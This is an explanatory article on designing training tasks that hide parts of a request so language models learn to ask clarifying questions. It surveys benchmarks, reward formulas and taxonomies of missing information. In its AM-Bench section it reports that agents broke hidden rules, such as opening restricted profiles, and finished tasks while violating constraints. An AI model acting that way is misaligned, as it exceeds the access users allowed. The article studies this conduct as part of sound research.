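# Building training tasks with hidden user intents to teach language models to ask questions

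## What a hidden-intent training task is

A hidden-intent training task is designed to teach a language model to ask questions, rather than make assumptions, when a request leaves out details that matter to the user, such as how long a text should be, who will read it, or what it must not mention. The task's builder starts with a request that specifies every detail, hides some of those details from the model, and rewards the model when its output still matches them. The model will sometimes guess correctly, but asking is more reliable for many details, so training on many such tasks should make the model more likely to ask.

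A hidden-intent training task starts with a complete task, meaning a request together with every detail needed to judge whether a result is what the user wanted. For example, an office manager might want the model to "write a 300-word announcement in French, for staff, of the office move on 12 May, without naming the new landlord." The model receives only the visible request, "Write an announcement about the office move". The training environment holds the rest, called the hidden intent, which can include the user's goal, preferences or constraints.

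### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

The office manager's short message is an underspecified request because it lacks information needed to do the task as the user wants. It is clear enough what kind of text the user wants, but a model can't infer the date from the message. An ambiguous request has two or more readings, and a model could act on any of them. For example, "Work on the office announcement" could mean writing a new draft or correcting an old one.

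*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones by what is uncertain. An ambiguous request leaves unclear which problem the user means to pose, while an underspecified one poses a clear problem but omits a fact needed to solve it. The paper adds that ambiguity tends to show in the wording, which contains the competing readings, while a missing detail leaves no trace. A model can fill in the detail without saying so and answer confidently, and the user can rarely tell what the model lacked. This is much of the reason to start from complete tasks and remove details, because the person who removed them has a list of what is missing, whereas someone who collects short requests from real users can only guess.

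Researchers distinguish ambiguity from missing detail in different ways. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) counts "Who was the president?" as ambiguous because it doesn't specify the year, though the year could also be called a missing detail. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses "intent ambiguity" for an unclear goal, as in "help me work on this text", and "detail absence" for a clear goal with a missing parameter, as when someone asks for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget. These differences affect how to read the figures below, because a model may handle ambiguous trivia questions differently from requests for laptop recommendations.

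### How rarely models ask

Zhang and colleagues analysed 5,000 queries sent to a commercial AI assistant. Over half lacked critical information, and the models they tested asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases. Larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones. The team also built VagueBench, a set of test requests made by removing information from real queries. They used it to measure each model's ask rate, the share of requests on which it asks a question before answering. On the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 asked 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. Later models may behave differently.

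A standing instruction that encouraged questions made the open model Qwen3.5-27B ask more often but hardly improved its judgement about when to ask. When the same researchers added the instruction, the model's ask rate rose from 1.6% to 38.4% on requests with a blurred goal, but it also rose to 42.8% on requests that were already complete.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled logs of ordinary use from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45%. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns. People playing the assistant in a comparison dataset also clarified in 2% of turns, so the chatbots' rate is little evidence by itself that they ask too rarely. But users restated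 or repaired an earlier instruction in roughly 23% of their turns with chatbots, against about 7% with a person playing the assistant. The comparison is loose because the datasets cover different tasks.

Models often seem to recognize that a question is ambiguous but answer it without asking what the user meant. Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which factual questions have more than one reading. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly flagged roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they had to respond to the same questions normally, they nearly always answered outright, and even the model that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages lowered the rate further. The models were old by the time the paper appeared in May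 2026 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, Qwen2.5 and earlier), and the recognition figures somewhat overstate their ability, because many also called clear questions ambiguous. Even so, the gap between 60% and 5% is hard to explain by a lack of ability and looks more like a habit.

### Where the habit comes from

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate curated replies in example conversations (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The model learns to ask questions only if the examples contain them, and few do. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) found that the assistant asked a question in 11.83% of samples from UltraChat, a public set of such conversations, and only some of those questions sought missing information.

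Language models tend not to ask questions in large part because their training prompts are complete. When a prompt contains everything the task needs, the right reply is an answer, and asking a question would be a mistake. Benchmarks reinforce this tendency. *When and What to Ask* (2026) points out that they typically present a fully specified query and grade only the final answer, without checking whether asking could have improved it.

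The later stage is preference training, in which people or other models compare candidate replies and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the way annotators judge replies discourages clarifying questions. Annotators rank candidates for the next reply without seeing how the conversation would continue, so a clarifying question looks unfinished next to a full answer, even one that presumes what the user meant.

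They offered this as speculation, but Shaikh and colleagues had already published evidence for it in 2023. In UltraFeedback, a public set of ranked replies, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, against 18.35% of the rejected ones. The team then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, first with supervised fine-tuning and then on preferences. At intervals they compared its replies in emotional-support conversations with those of human supporters, checking whether it asked questions and acknowledged what the other person had said at the same points. Supervised fine-tuning had no measurable effect on the match, but preference training steadily worsened it. A second family of models, already trained on human preferences by its makers, showed similar declines. This is fairly direct evidence against preference data, though it comes from small models and one kind of conversation.

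### From ranking questions to simulated conversations

Researchers were measuring the value of questions before today's chatbots existed. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, gathered about 77,000 posts from three StackExchange help forums, each with a clarifying question from another user and the answer it drew, and trained a neural network to rank candidate questions. They valued a question by how much each possible answer would improve the post, weighted by how likely that answer was and summed over all the answers. The experts they hired rarely agreed on the best question for a post, but most posts had several questions that both experts in a pair accepted, which is a good reason to reward a question for the information it obtains rather than its similarity to a reference question. Researchers later tried prompting large language models to ask questions, but *Reasoning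 While Asking* (2026) notes that these methods often depended on fixed templates that carried over poorly to new tasks. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues point out in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) that developers had already trained older dialogue systems on simulated users. In 2024, two groups used simulated conversations to teach large language models to ask. Zhang and colleagues had simulated users, each with a different intended answer, reply to the model's clarifying question, and preferred the question to a direct answer only if more of those users ended up with what they wanted. This raised the accuracy score of the final answers by 4 to 5% compared with ordinary preference labels. STaR-GATE, also from 2024, gave its simulated users private goals. In 2026, Pranav M R and colleagues removed known details from complete descriptions and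 rewarded the model for the share it recovered.

### The parts of an episode

An episode is one training conversation, from the visible request to the final result and its reward. Pranav M R and colleagues worked with descriptions of images, but their design carries over easily to office announcements. One language model splits the complete task into separate details and writes a yes-or-no check for each. The builder's program then picks the hidden details at random, favouring the important ones. Another language model rewrites the remaining details as a natural-sounding message, which is the visible request.

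The model in training now asks its questions, and a simulated user answers them. This is a further language model that holds the complete task and follows a disclosure rule, an instruction that fixes what it may reveal and in reply to which questions. Here the rule is to answer only what the model asks, to volunteer nothing, and to avoid answers that the complete task does not clearly support. When the questions end, the model writes its final result. A judge, one more language model, runs the checks for the hidden details and computes the reward:

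$$r = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i \, c_i(y)}{\sum_{i \in H} w_i}$$

*H* is the set of hidden details, *w* is the importance of a detail, and *c(y)* is 1 if the result *y* passes that detail's check and 0 otherwise. The reward is the share of the missing information that the result includes. The researchers trained with equal weights, which gave almost the same scores as importance weights (correlation of at least 0.985).

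The office-move request has five hidden details: the announcement's length, its language, its readers, the date of the move and the requirement not to mention the landlord. Suppose the model asks when the move is, and the simulated user answers 12 May. The model then asks which language to write in, and the user answers French. Without asking anything else, the model writes an announcement of about 150 words in French, addressed to colleagues, that includes the date and doesn't mention the landlord. The judge passes every detail except the length, so with equal weights the reward is 4/5, or 0.8.

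The model would have earned half of that reward, 0.4, without asking any questions, by answering immediately in English and leaving the date blank. It could have guessed that an announcement of an office move is meant for staff, and it was very unlikely to name a landlord it had never heard of. Builders make this comparison by measuring a no-question baseline, which is the score a model gets when it isn't allowed to ask anything. There are also formal tests of whether a given detail is needed at all.

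### Turning episodes into training

Supervised fine-tuning can use episodes without editing them. The builder runs many episodes, keeps the conversations that scored well, and trains the model to imitate those.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The model attempts the same visible request several times. Training then makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its reward was above the group's average, and less likely if it was below.

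Training might compare the 0.8 episode, in which the model asks for the date and the language, with two other attempts at the same request. The second attempt asks about the readers and the language and scores 0.6, and the third answers at once, in English, and scores 0.4. The average is 0.6, so training reinforces the first attempt and discourages the third. The second is neither reinforced nor discouraged, because half of what it asked about was a detail the others got right without asking. Pranav M R and colleagues, who ran 32 attempts per request, rely on this comparison to cancel out details that every attempt guesses correctly, since these raise the average as much as they raise each score.

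In the VagueBench study, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B in two ways, by imitating the best conversations and with a variant of GRPO. Imitation raised the model's ask rate on the vaguest requests from 2.0% to 85.6%, and the GRPO variant reached 91.2%. On complete requests, the two trained models asked 6.4% and 5.2% of the time, respectively. Most of the change in behaviour therefore came from good examples alone. The GRPO variant led to somewhat better questions, which recovered 0.87 hidden pieces of information per turn, compared with 0.80 for imitation. In standard GRPO, the model in training generates the competing questions itself, but here a stronger language model that could see the missing information wrote them in advance.

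## Choosing which kinds of information to leave out

If a builder hides details at random, the model mostly practises asking about the kinds of detail that are most common in the complete tasks. A set made from writing requests, for example, will have plenty of missing lengths and deadlines but hardly any missing file names. To control the mix, the builder can list categories of missing information (a taxonomy), have the program that makes the training tasks remove details by category, and count the tasks in each category. After training, a separate score for each category shows which kinds of missing information the model still fails to ask about.

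In *ODUTQA-MDC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated 25,105 questions for a system to answer from a database of property sales, land auctions and company finances. They labelled each gap in a question by whether it obscures which table to look in, which rows to select, or which column holds the answer. Of the 7,892 questions with one kind of gap, 4,421 are unclear about the rows and 3,274 about the table. Only 197 are unclear about the column, as when someone asks how the environment is but wants the share of green space. The team balanced the set by whether a question had no gap, one kind or several, which left the kinds themselves very uneven. A model trained on this set would get little practice with questions that are unclear only about the column, although the 12,118 questions with mixed gaps probably add some practice with unclear columns.

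### Three taxonomies

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a test set of about 12,000 questions, includes an early taxonomy for large language models, with eight categories under three headings.

| Heading | Category | Example | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with what the model knows | Unfamiliar | The price of a Samsung Chromecast | Which product the user means, since the model knows only a Google Chromecast |
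| | Contradiction | Sorting sentences by an unstated rule, from examples that fit two rules | Whether the rule is about people or indoor places |
| Unclear wording | Lexical | The source of Nile | The river or a board game of that name |
| | Semantic | When he landed on the moon | Who "he" is |
| Missing element | Whom | Gifts for my mother | What she likes |
| | When | Argentina's goals in the World Cup | Which year |
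| | Where | How to reach New York | The starting point |
| | What | Who played Thanos in *Guardians of the Galaxy* | The film, the series or the game |

The strongest model in the study, a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, told ambiguous questions from clear ones with an average accuracy of 54%. The researchers also sampled its unhelpful clarifying questions from each category. In the category where an element was missing, about half of these asked about the wrong thing. In the other two categories, most were too vague or asked for something the user had already made clear. The model is long out of date, but this kind of breakdown would still help someone building training tasks, because a model that asks about the wrong thing needs different training from one that asks too vaguely.

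CLAMBER works best for questions with factual answers. In the office-move request, the length of the announcement and the ban on naming the landlord would both fall under "what", the category for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere.

The next two taxonomies are for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a file system or a web browser. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, examined 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company, and noted which kinds of information made agents fail or diverge when it was absent. They arrived at four dimensions:

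- **Goal** is what to produce and what counts as finished. "Write the summary" doesn't say which summary.
- **Constraint** covers the rules, limits and methods for doing the work. A request to list the top customers may not say whether to rank them by revenue or by number.
- **Input** is where the material comes from. "The latest dataset" could be any of several files.
- **Context** is background knowledge, such as which people "the team" refers to.

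LHAW divides these further into 17 subdimensions. VagueBench, by comparison, has just two layers, for unclear goals and missing details.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the names goal, context and constraint for its three domains, but with different meanings. Its context domain includes the files and data sources that LHAW classifies as input. Its constraints are mainly about which actions the agent may take, what it may open, what needs approval and what it must leave intact.

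AM-Bench has two incomplete versions of each task for every domain, one ambiguous and one with the information missing. In a file-counting task, the complete request is for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous-goal version is a request for a suitable summary of the file, and the missing-goal version names the file but not the output. In a sales-report task, the complete request identifies the authoritative source. With ambiguous context, the request refers only to the available sources, and with missing context it also omits how to submit the report. In a scheduling task, the agent must not open protected profiles. The ambiguous version forbids only clearly secret material, while the tool descriptions make the profiles sound useful for the submission. The missing version has no prohibition.

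### Sorting the office-move details

LHAW's subdimensions give each detail of the office-move request a place, but most of the details could reasonably go somewhere else.

| Hidden detail | Best fit in LHAW | Also plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 words | Constraint: a limit or quantity | Goal: part of what to produce |
| In French | Goal: the form of the output | Context: a convention of the company |
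| For staff | Goal: whom the text is for | Context: the recipient |
| Move on 12 May | Goal: content the text must include | Input: a fact to look up in a calendar |
| No mention of the landlord | Constraint: something to exclude | Context: a company rule |

Some of this overlap is in LHAW itself. Its example of an unclear goal is the request for a summary, which leaves out both whom the summary is for and how long it should be. But LHAW lists limits and quantities as subdimensions of constraint, and its description of context mentions missing recipients.

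CLAMBER's categories can be hard to tell apart too. *TIPS* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts a question's CLAMBER category from a language model's internal activity. Across eight models, it recognized unclear references, such as an unexplained "he", at least 90% of the time. But it often confused the categories "what", "when", "where" and "whom" with one another and with other categories. Some of this confusion may come from the classifier rather than the categories, because it also found a fault in about 70% of the questions that had none.

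Overlap between categories does little harm if the same kind of detail always gets the same label. If a labelling model calls length a goal in one task and a constraint in the next, the builder's counts and the scores by category mean little. Labelling by subdimension helps, because "a limit or quantity" leaves less room for interpretation than "constraint".

None of the five details is naturally an input, so a builder who wants the model to ask which file to use has to add tasks that involve files.

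### What agents do when each kind is missing

Huang, Li and colleagues adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, covering work such as scheduling meetings, repairing software and setting up permissions. Each task had a complete request and six incomplete versions, for a total of 336 test cases. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and carries out its tool calls). They ran each combination of test case, model and harness three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

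A program scored each run for completion and compliance. Completion meant that the agent produced the required result by the required steps. Compliance meant that it broke none of the rules in the full request, including any it hadn't seen. A run had to meet both criteria to succeed. The table also gives the ask rate and the average number of tokens per run (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes).

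| Request | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 | 5.8% |
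| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 | 4.9% |

An unclear goal cut completion by an average of 57.2 percentage points across the ambiguous and missing versions. Unclear context cut it by 51.3 points, and agents used about 66,600 more tokens per run, probably because they searched for and compared possible sources. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0. When the constraint was missing, agents finished as often as with the complete request, but every run that finished broke a rule.

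Nobody answered the agents' questions, which affects these figures because an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about the goal usually counted as not finishing. Some of the requests with missing constraints also did more than leave out a rule. The scheduling request, for example, included an instruction to use any validation material that seemed useful, which encouraged the agent to open the restricted files. The fall in compliance to 4.7% therefore overstates the effect of the omission alone.

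Constraints in LHAW's sense behave differently, because a wrong threshold or filter usually makes the result wrong. On MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve all the complete tasks that Pu and colleagues selected, given three attempts. It solved 37% of those with a constraint removed, 41% with an input removed and 42% with part of the goal removed. Letting it ask a simulated user questions raised the figure for constraints by 41 points. It still solved 92% of the tasks with missing context, but only 12 of the test requests were of this kind. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, missing goals lowered performance most for all four models tested. The ranking of categories depends on the kind of work, so a builder shouldn't assume that a ranking from one field will hold in another.

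### Rewarding questions about constraints

An agent that doesn't know what to produce soon gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask. If it doesn't know about a restriction, it finishes the job without noticing a problem, and the harm appears only when someone checks the result against that restriction. This probably explains much of the gap in ask rates, which were 31.8% with missing goals and 4.9% with missing constraints.

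Answering the questions agents already ask would do little to help when a request is missing constraints. Huang, Li and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by taking each run in which the agent asked a question and replacing its score with the same system's average score on the complete request. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the request was missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% when it was missing constraints.

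Training won't correct this if the reward depends only on whether the work is finished. An attempt that asks about the rule would then earn no more than one that breaks it, and any penalty for extra questions would discourage asking. The builder has to include the hidden constraint in the reward's checks.

GRPO only works when some attempts at a task score higher than others. If each attempt had a 4.9% chance of including a question, about two-thirds of groups of eight would contain none. If all eight attempts in such a group broke the hidden constraint, the model would learn nothing about it from that group. A builder may need to first train the model on example conversations in which it asks what it must avoid, or add a separate reward for asking about the hidden constraint.

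The model must also be able to break the rule, and the short office-move request gives it little chance to do so. If the task came with a folder containing the lease, the model might well include the name in its writing, so asking whether anything is confidential would be useful.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) based rewards on the category of missing information. They removed categories of information from complete software issues, which are reports of bugs or requested changes, and an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then estimated how strongly each category was associated with success, and rewarded a small model for asking about the categories with the strongest association. The agent fixed as many issues with answers to the small model's questions as with answers to GPT-5's, although the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions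 and GPT-5 asked 5.1. The rewards also favoured questions that a user could answer, so this result can't be attributed to the categories alone.

This method can underrate constraints. The team measured success by whether the repaired code passed its tests, so an instruction that no test covers, such as leaving a certain file alone, would get little weight even if the user cared about it a lot.

### Categories from linguistics and from failures

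CLAMBER's categories come largely from the study of language and search queries. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) has a more strictly linguistic scheme, with categories for expressions missing a necessary component, words or references with several meanings, and questions that leave the perspective or level of detail open. Categories like these apply to any request and don't go out of date when models improve. But a builder can't tell from them whether a gap matters. A request written in French may not specify the language of the reply, yet almost any model would answer in French.

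Categories based on failures start from gaps that caused trouble for at least some agents. But these categories depend on the tasks and agents used. LHAW's categories come from 33 tasks in one simulated company, and newer agents may handle some of the same gaps. An evaluation also reveals only the failures its checks cover.

Task designers can also start from what people leave out. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research assistant, and compared the first and last versions of questions that the researchers had reworded. Of the 176 last versions that contained something new, 45% added the scope of the question (such as a period or place), 37% added a precise technical term, and 33% added a preference about the answer. Three people are a small sample. In LHAW, missing terminology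 means jargon that the agent doesn't understand, whereas these users may not have known the right word themselves. Asking such a user for the correct term won't help, but offering a few candidates might.

How often people omit something is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied 112 issues that experts had marked as badly underspecified. Only 3% lacked the software version or environment, but this information had a comparatively strong association with success. The confidence intervals overlap, so the estimates can't support a firm ranking. For training, failures seem a better basis for choosing categories, and records of real requests are useful for deciding how often each should appear.

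### What the taxonomies leave out

Removing a detail always makes a request broader, so the model learns to ask questions that narrow it down. Some requests start out too narrow, as when someone asks for flights to one London airport though any would do. *Clarifying Ambiguities* (2025) points out that people commonly broaden a search when they rephrase it, and that research on clarifying questions has studied broadening much less than narrowing.

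The taxonomies also cover only users who have already decided what they want, since every hidden detail comes from a complete task and so has a correct value. The real office manager may not have thought about whether to name the landlord, or may know what tone is right only after seeing a draft. Wen and colleagues note that people doing research may not yet understand what they need to know. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) similarly notes that in open-ended tasks the missing information is often a subjective goal or a trade-off with no single correct answer. A useful question would then set out some options and their consequences, but a model rewarded only for recovering fixed details gets no practice at asking such questions.

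If learning to ask about one category of missing information taught a model to ask about the rest, a builder could worry less about covering them all. No published study seems to have tested this by training on some categories and holding out others. *Pause or Fabricate?* comes closest, having trained models on maths problems with a condition deleted and found that they also improved in other domains. But the paper acknowledges that its deletions cover only a narrow set of missing information, and testing models in other domains doesn't test whether they ask about new categories.

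LHAW's labels would make it fairly simple to train a model on tasks with missing goals and inputs, then measure how often it asks when constraints are missing. Transfer from goals to constraints looks least likely, since a model could learn to ask whenever it gets stuck and still never ask about a missing rule that doesn't stop it from continuing. Until someone runs this experiment, it is safer for the training set to include every category that matters.

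## Removing details from complete tasks

After deciding which kinds of information to leave out, a builder has to remove them from the complete tasks. The visible request should read like something a person would type. To score the result, the builder also needs an exact record of what was removed. Most methods use a language model to cut and rewrite the tasks. They differ mainly in which parts they remove and what, if anything, they replace them with.

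### From a complete description to a visible request

Pranav M R and colleagues published the prompt for every step of their procedure, so another builder can copy it. Their complete tasks come from DOCCI, a dataset of photographs that people have described in great detail. In full, the steps are:

1. The language model that splits the description puts one fact in each detail, worded so that it makes sense on its own. It also gives the detail a weight from 0 to 1, according to how much the image would change if the detail were different.
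2. A program draws the number of details to hide, *k*. Every whole number from 1 to 15 is equally likely.
3. The program picks *k* details one at a time, with probabilities proportional to their weights. It treats any weight below 0.05 as 0.05, so even a trivial detail has some chance.
4. The rewriting model turns the other details into a request of one to three casual sentences. It has to keep all of these details and must not state or hint at any hidden one.

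In the office-move request, suppose the weights are 0.9 each for the language and the date, 0.6 for the landlord rule, and 0.3 each for the length and the readers. The weights add up to 3.0, so the program picks the language first 30% of the time and the length first 10% of the time. If it picks the language first, the remaining weights add up to 2.1 and the date's chance of being picked next rises to 43%. Suppose the program draws *k* = 3 and hides the language, the landlord rule and the length. The visible request might then be "Can you write something telling staff that we're moving offices on 12 May?"

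The researchers discarded any description with fewer than 20 details so that every request would keep at least five. This removed 1,521 of their 2,000 descriptions. Someone whose tasks have fewer details would have to lower the maximum for *k* instead.

Separate details can still depend on each other. One test description, of a caution sign, has 22 details, including that the sign shows a horse and buggy and that they face right. The program happened to hide both. If it had hidden only the first, the request couldn't have mentioned the direction without revealing that the sign shows something that can face right. The prompt requires the rewriting model to rephrase such details but also to keep every fact that isn't hidden, and it couldn't have done both in this case. Hiding dependent details together would avoid the problem.

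### Scoring the recovered details

The reward, which the researchers call recovered utility, is the weighted share of the hidden details that the final result gets right. Suppose the model's announcement is in French and doesn't name the landlord, but is far too long. Its recovered utility is:

$$u_{\text{rec}} = \frac{0.9 + 0.6}{0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3} \approx 0.83$$

Without weights, two details out of three give 0.67.

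The two scores differ widely here because there are only three hidden details and their weights are far apart. The caution sign has eight hidden details, with weights from 0.5 to 0.9. A result that missed the horse and buggy, and so also the direction they face, would score 0.70 with weights and 0.75 without. Small gaps like this help explain why the average scores from the two methods never differed by more than 0.014 in the researchers' tests.

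The formula leaves out the details the model could see from the start. In the office-move example, these are the date and the readers, which make up 1.2 of the total weight of 3.0, or 40%. If the announcement gets both right, its score over all five details is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.9. Any rise in recovered utility raises this overall score, so a model that maximizes one also maximizes the other.

That only holds if the model preserves what the user already told it. Pranav M R and colleagues instruct the model to do this and assume it does, but the reward doesn't penalize it for getting a visible detail wrong. For example, an announcement in French with the wrong date would lose no reward. For tasks where such mistakes are likely, it would be safer to run the checks for the visible details as well.

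Prohibitions also need different checks. The judge in the image study fails a detail whenever the text doesn't mention it, which makes sense for a blue sky. For the landlord rule, the user wants the name left out, so the text must pass only if it doesn't mention the name.

### Deleting a detail or blurring it

The image study hides a detail by leaving it out. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues compared leaving a detail out with two ways of replacing it with something vaguer.

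The pipeline first has a language model mark short, removable segments of a request. The model rates each segment for how badly a wrong value would damage the task (criticality) and how easily an agent could work out the right value (guessability). Each rating is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the pipeline ranks segments by criticality × (1 − guessability). The exact name of an output file might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of an input file that the agent could find by listing a folder might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

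The model then removes the segment in one of three ways. "Delete" takes it out and adjusts the sentence, "vaguify" replaces it with vague language, and "genericize" replaces it with a generic phrase. The paper's example is a request to format a spreadsheet:

| Version | Colour of the header cells | Position of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sky blue, with its exact colour code | Horizontally centred |
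| Delete | No colour given | "in their cells" |
| Vaguify | "a specific shade of blue" | Centred |
| Genericize | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned" |

Two of these replacements are poor. Deleting the alignment leaves an instruction to make sure all cell values are in their cells, which nobody would write. Making it vaguer hides almost nothing, since most people would take "centred" to mean horizontally centred.

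The team applied each method to the same 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany and gave the agent, Gemini 3 Flash, several attempts at each. At least one of three attempts succeeded on 29.6% of the requests with deleted segments, 27.5% of the genericized ones and 19.2% of the vaguified ones. The agent failed every attempt on 146 of the requests with deleted segments and 173 of the vaguified ones.

Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas the agent may notice a detail that is simply left out. If the folder contains a file, the agent can act on that file and has little reason to stop.

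The evidence for this explanation is mixed. One of the team's examples of a misleading phrase, "an appropriate color", comes from genericizing, which lowered success hardly more than deletion did. The comparison also used only one agent and measured its success, not how often it noticed the gap. The AM-Bench results offer some support, because agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. But they completed more of the ambiguous tasks than of those with missing goals, so vague wording doesn't always do more harm.

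This is a reason to train on tasks with vague wording as well as tasks with deleted details. A model trained only on deletions gets no practice asking about a phrase that seems to give the needed detail.

### Removing the goal before the details

VagueBench removes information from a request by first finding the words that make it clear. Zhang and colleagues call these words clarity anchors and sort them into two layers. Words in the intent layer, such as the verb "summarize" or the opening "help me", show what the user wants done. Words in the detail layer show how to do it by specifying the form of the answer or the part of the topic to cover.

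A language model uses the two layers to write two incomplete versions of each query. The paper's example of a complete query is "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". The intent-vague version weakens only the intent layer, giving "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The fully-vague version also removes most of the details and leaves "Help me work on this article".

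The complete queries contain an average of 1.36 goals and 4.63 details. The intent-vague versions keep 77.0% of this information, and the fully-vague versions keep 18.7%.

The remaining details can reveal a missing goal. An intent-vague version of the office-move request might be "Office move on 12 May, for staff, in French, 300 words, don't name the landlord". A 300-word text for staff about an office move is almost certainly an announcement, just as five bullet points on an article are almost certainly a summary. A model that responds without asking about the goal may therefore be making a sensible guess.

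One human annotator judged that 98% of a sample of 50 intent-vague queries called for a question, and a second judged that 96% did. Both saw the complete query next to the vague one, which makes the missing verb easy to notice. Their judgments therefore don't show that someone who read only the vague version would have been unsure what to do.

The method also depends on finding queries that are already complete. Of more than 100,000 queries to a commercial assistant, only 4,930 passed the filters. Nearly half failed a rule-based check for length and unsafe content, and another 39% were greetings, test messages or queries that made no sense without earlier context. The complete tasks therefore come from people who wrote unusually explicit messages, and when they are in a hurry, they may leave out different details than other people do.

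### Using tasks that already come in parts

Some tasks have labelled parts, so a builder can hide a part without first asking a language model to find the details. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses DOLOMITES, a collection of 519 writing-task templates from 266 professionals in 25 fields, including medicine, law and civil engineering. Each task has an objective, a procedure, input material and a specification of the output. The model sees only the objective and the input, because the researchers think users rarely state the procedure or the output specification outright.

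If the office manager's company had a template for announcements, the task could hide the template but still show the model that the office is moving and when. The model would have to ask how the company usually structures announcements, what it leaves out and how long they should be. This gap is plausible because an expert may follow a procedure so routinely that they forget to mention it. Hiding the template also avoids awkward rewritten sentences, because the visible parts stay as the expert wrote them.

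Every task hides the same two parts, so a model could learn to ask about procedure and format each time without checking whether the request already covers them. Hiding randomly chosen sentences from all four parts would prevent this but make some of the gaps less realistic.

Huang and colleagues also score questions differently. A question gets a reward of 1 if its answer would draw on any sentence in the hidden parts, and 0 otherwise. They chose this because judging a long final text gives little useful feedback early in training, when good questions are rare. But the model gets the same reward for learning the font as for learning the legal standard a report must meet, and it would get the reward again if it repeated a successful question. Recovered utility avoids both problems because it can weight the details and counts each of them once, in the final result.

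Requests that involve software tools also have labelled parts. A tool takes parameters, the values it needs to run, such as the date and address for a removal van. In *ASKTOACT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) started with requests paired with the correct tool calls and removed parameter values from the requests. For example, they removed "fried chicken" and "Lyft" from a request for dinner and a ride. The removed values serve as the correct answers, so a program can compare them with the model's tool call without a judge.

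They varied how much they removed, from nothing to parameters in several tool calls. Of the 3,684 resulting requests, 296 are complete, 1,008 lack one parameter, 488 lack several from the same call and 1,892 lack parameters from more than one call. Like LHAW, the method either deletes a value or replaces it with a more abstract phrase. A filter scores how similar the phrase is in meaning to the original value and rejects the request if the score is above 0.85. This should catch a replacement such as "crispy chicken", which gives away most of the answer.

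The filter misses clues elsewhere in the request. If someone wants a taxi to catch a 9 a.m. flight, the model can roughly work out the pickup time even after it is deleted. The method also can only remove information that a tool accepts as a parameter. A tool for sending email has fields for the recipients and the text, but no field for a name that the text must not mention, such as a landlord's.

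### Splitting an instruction over several turns

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split a complete instruction into pieces called shards and reveal them over several turns, so no information is permanently removed. The first shard gives the overall goal, and each of the others adds one fact or condition. In one school maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while some of them melt. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target of 60 snowballs and the melting in later turns.

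The simulated user reveals at most one piece per turn. It picks the piece that best fits the conversation, so a good question may get the model the relevant piece sooner. But the user keeps revealing pieces even if the model asks nothing, and stops only when the model answers correctly or no pieces are left.

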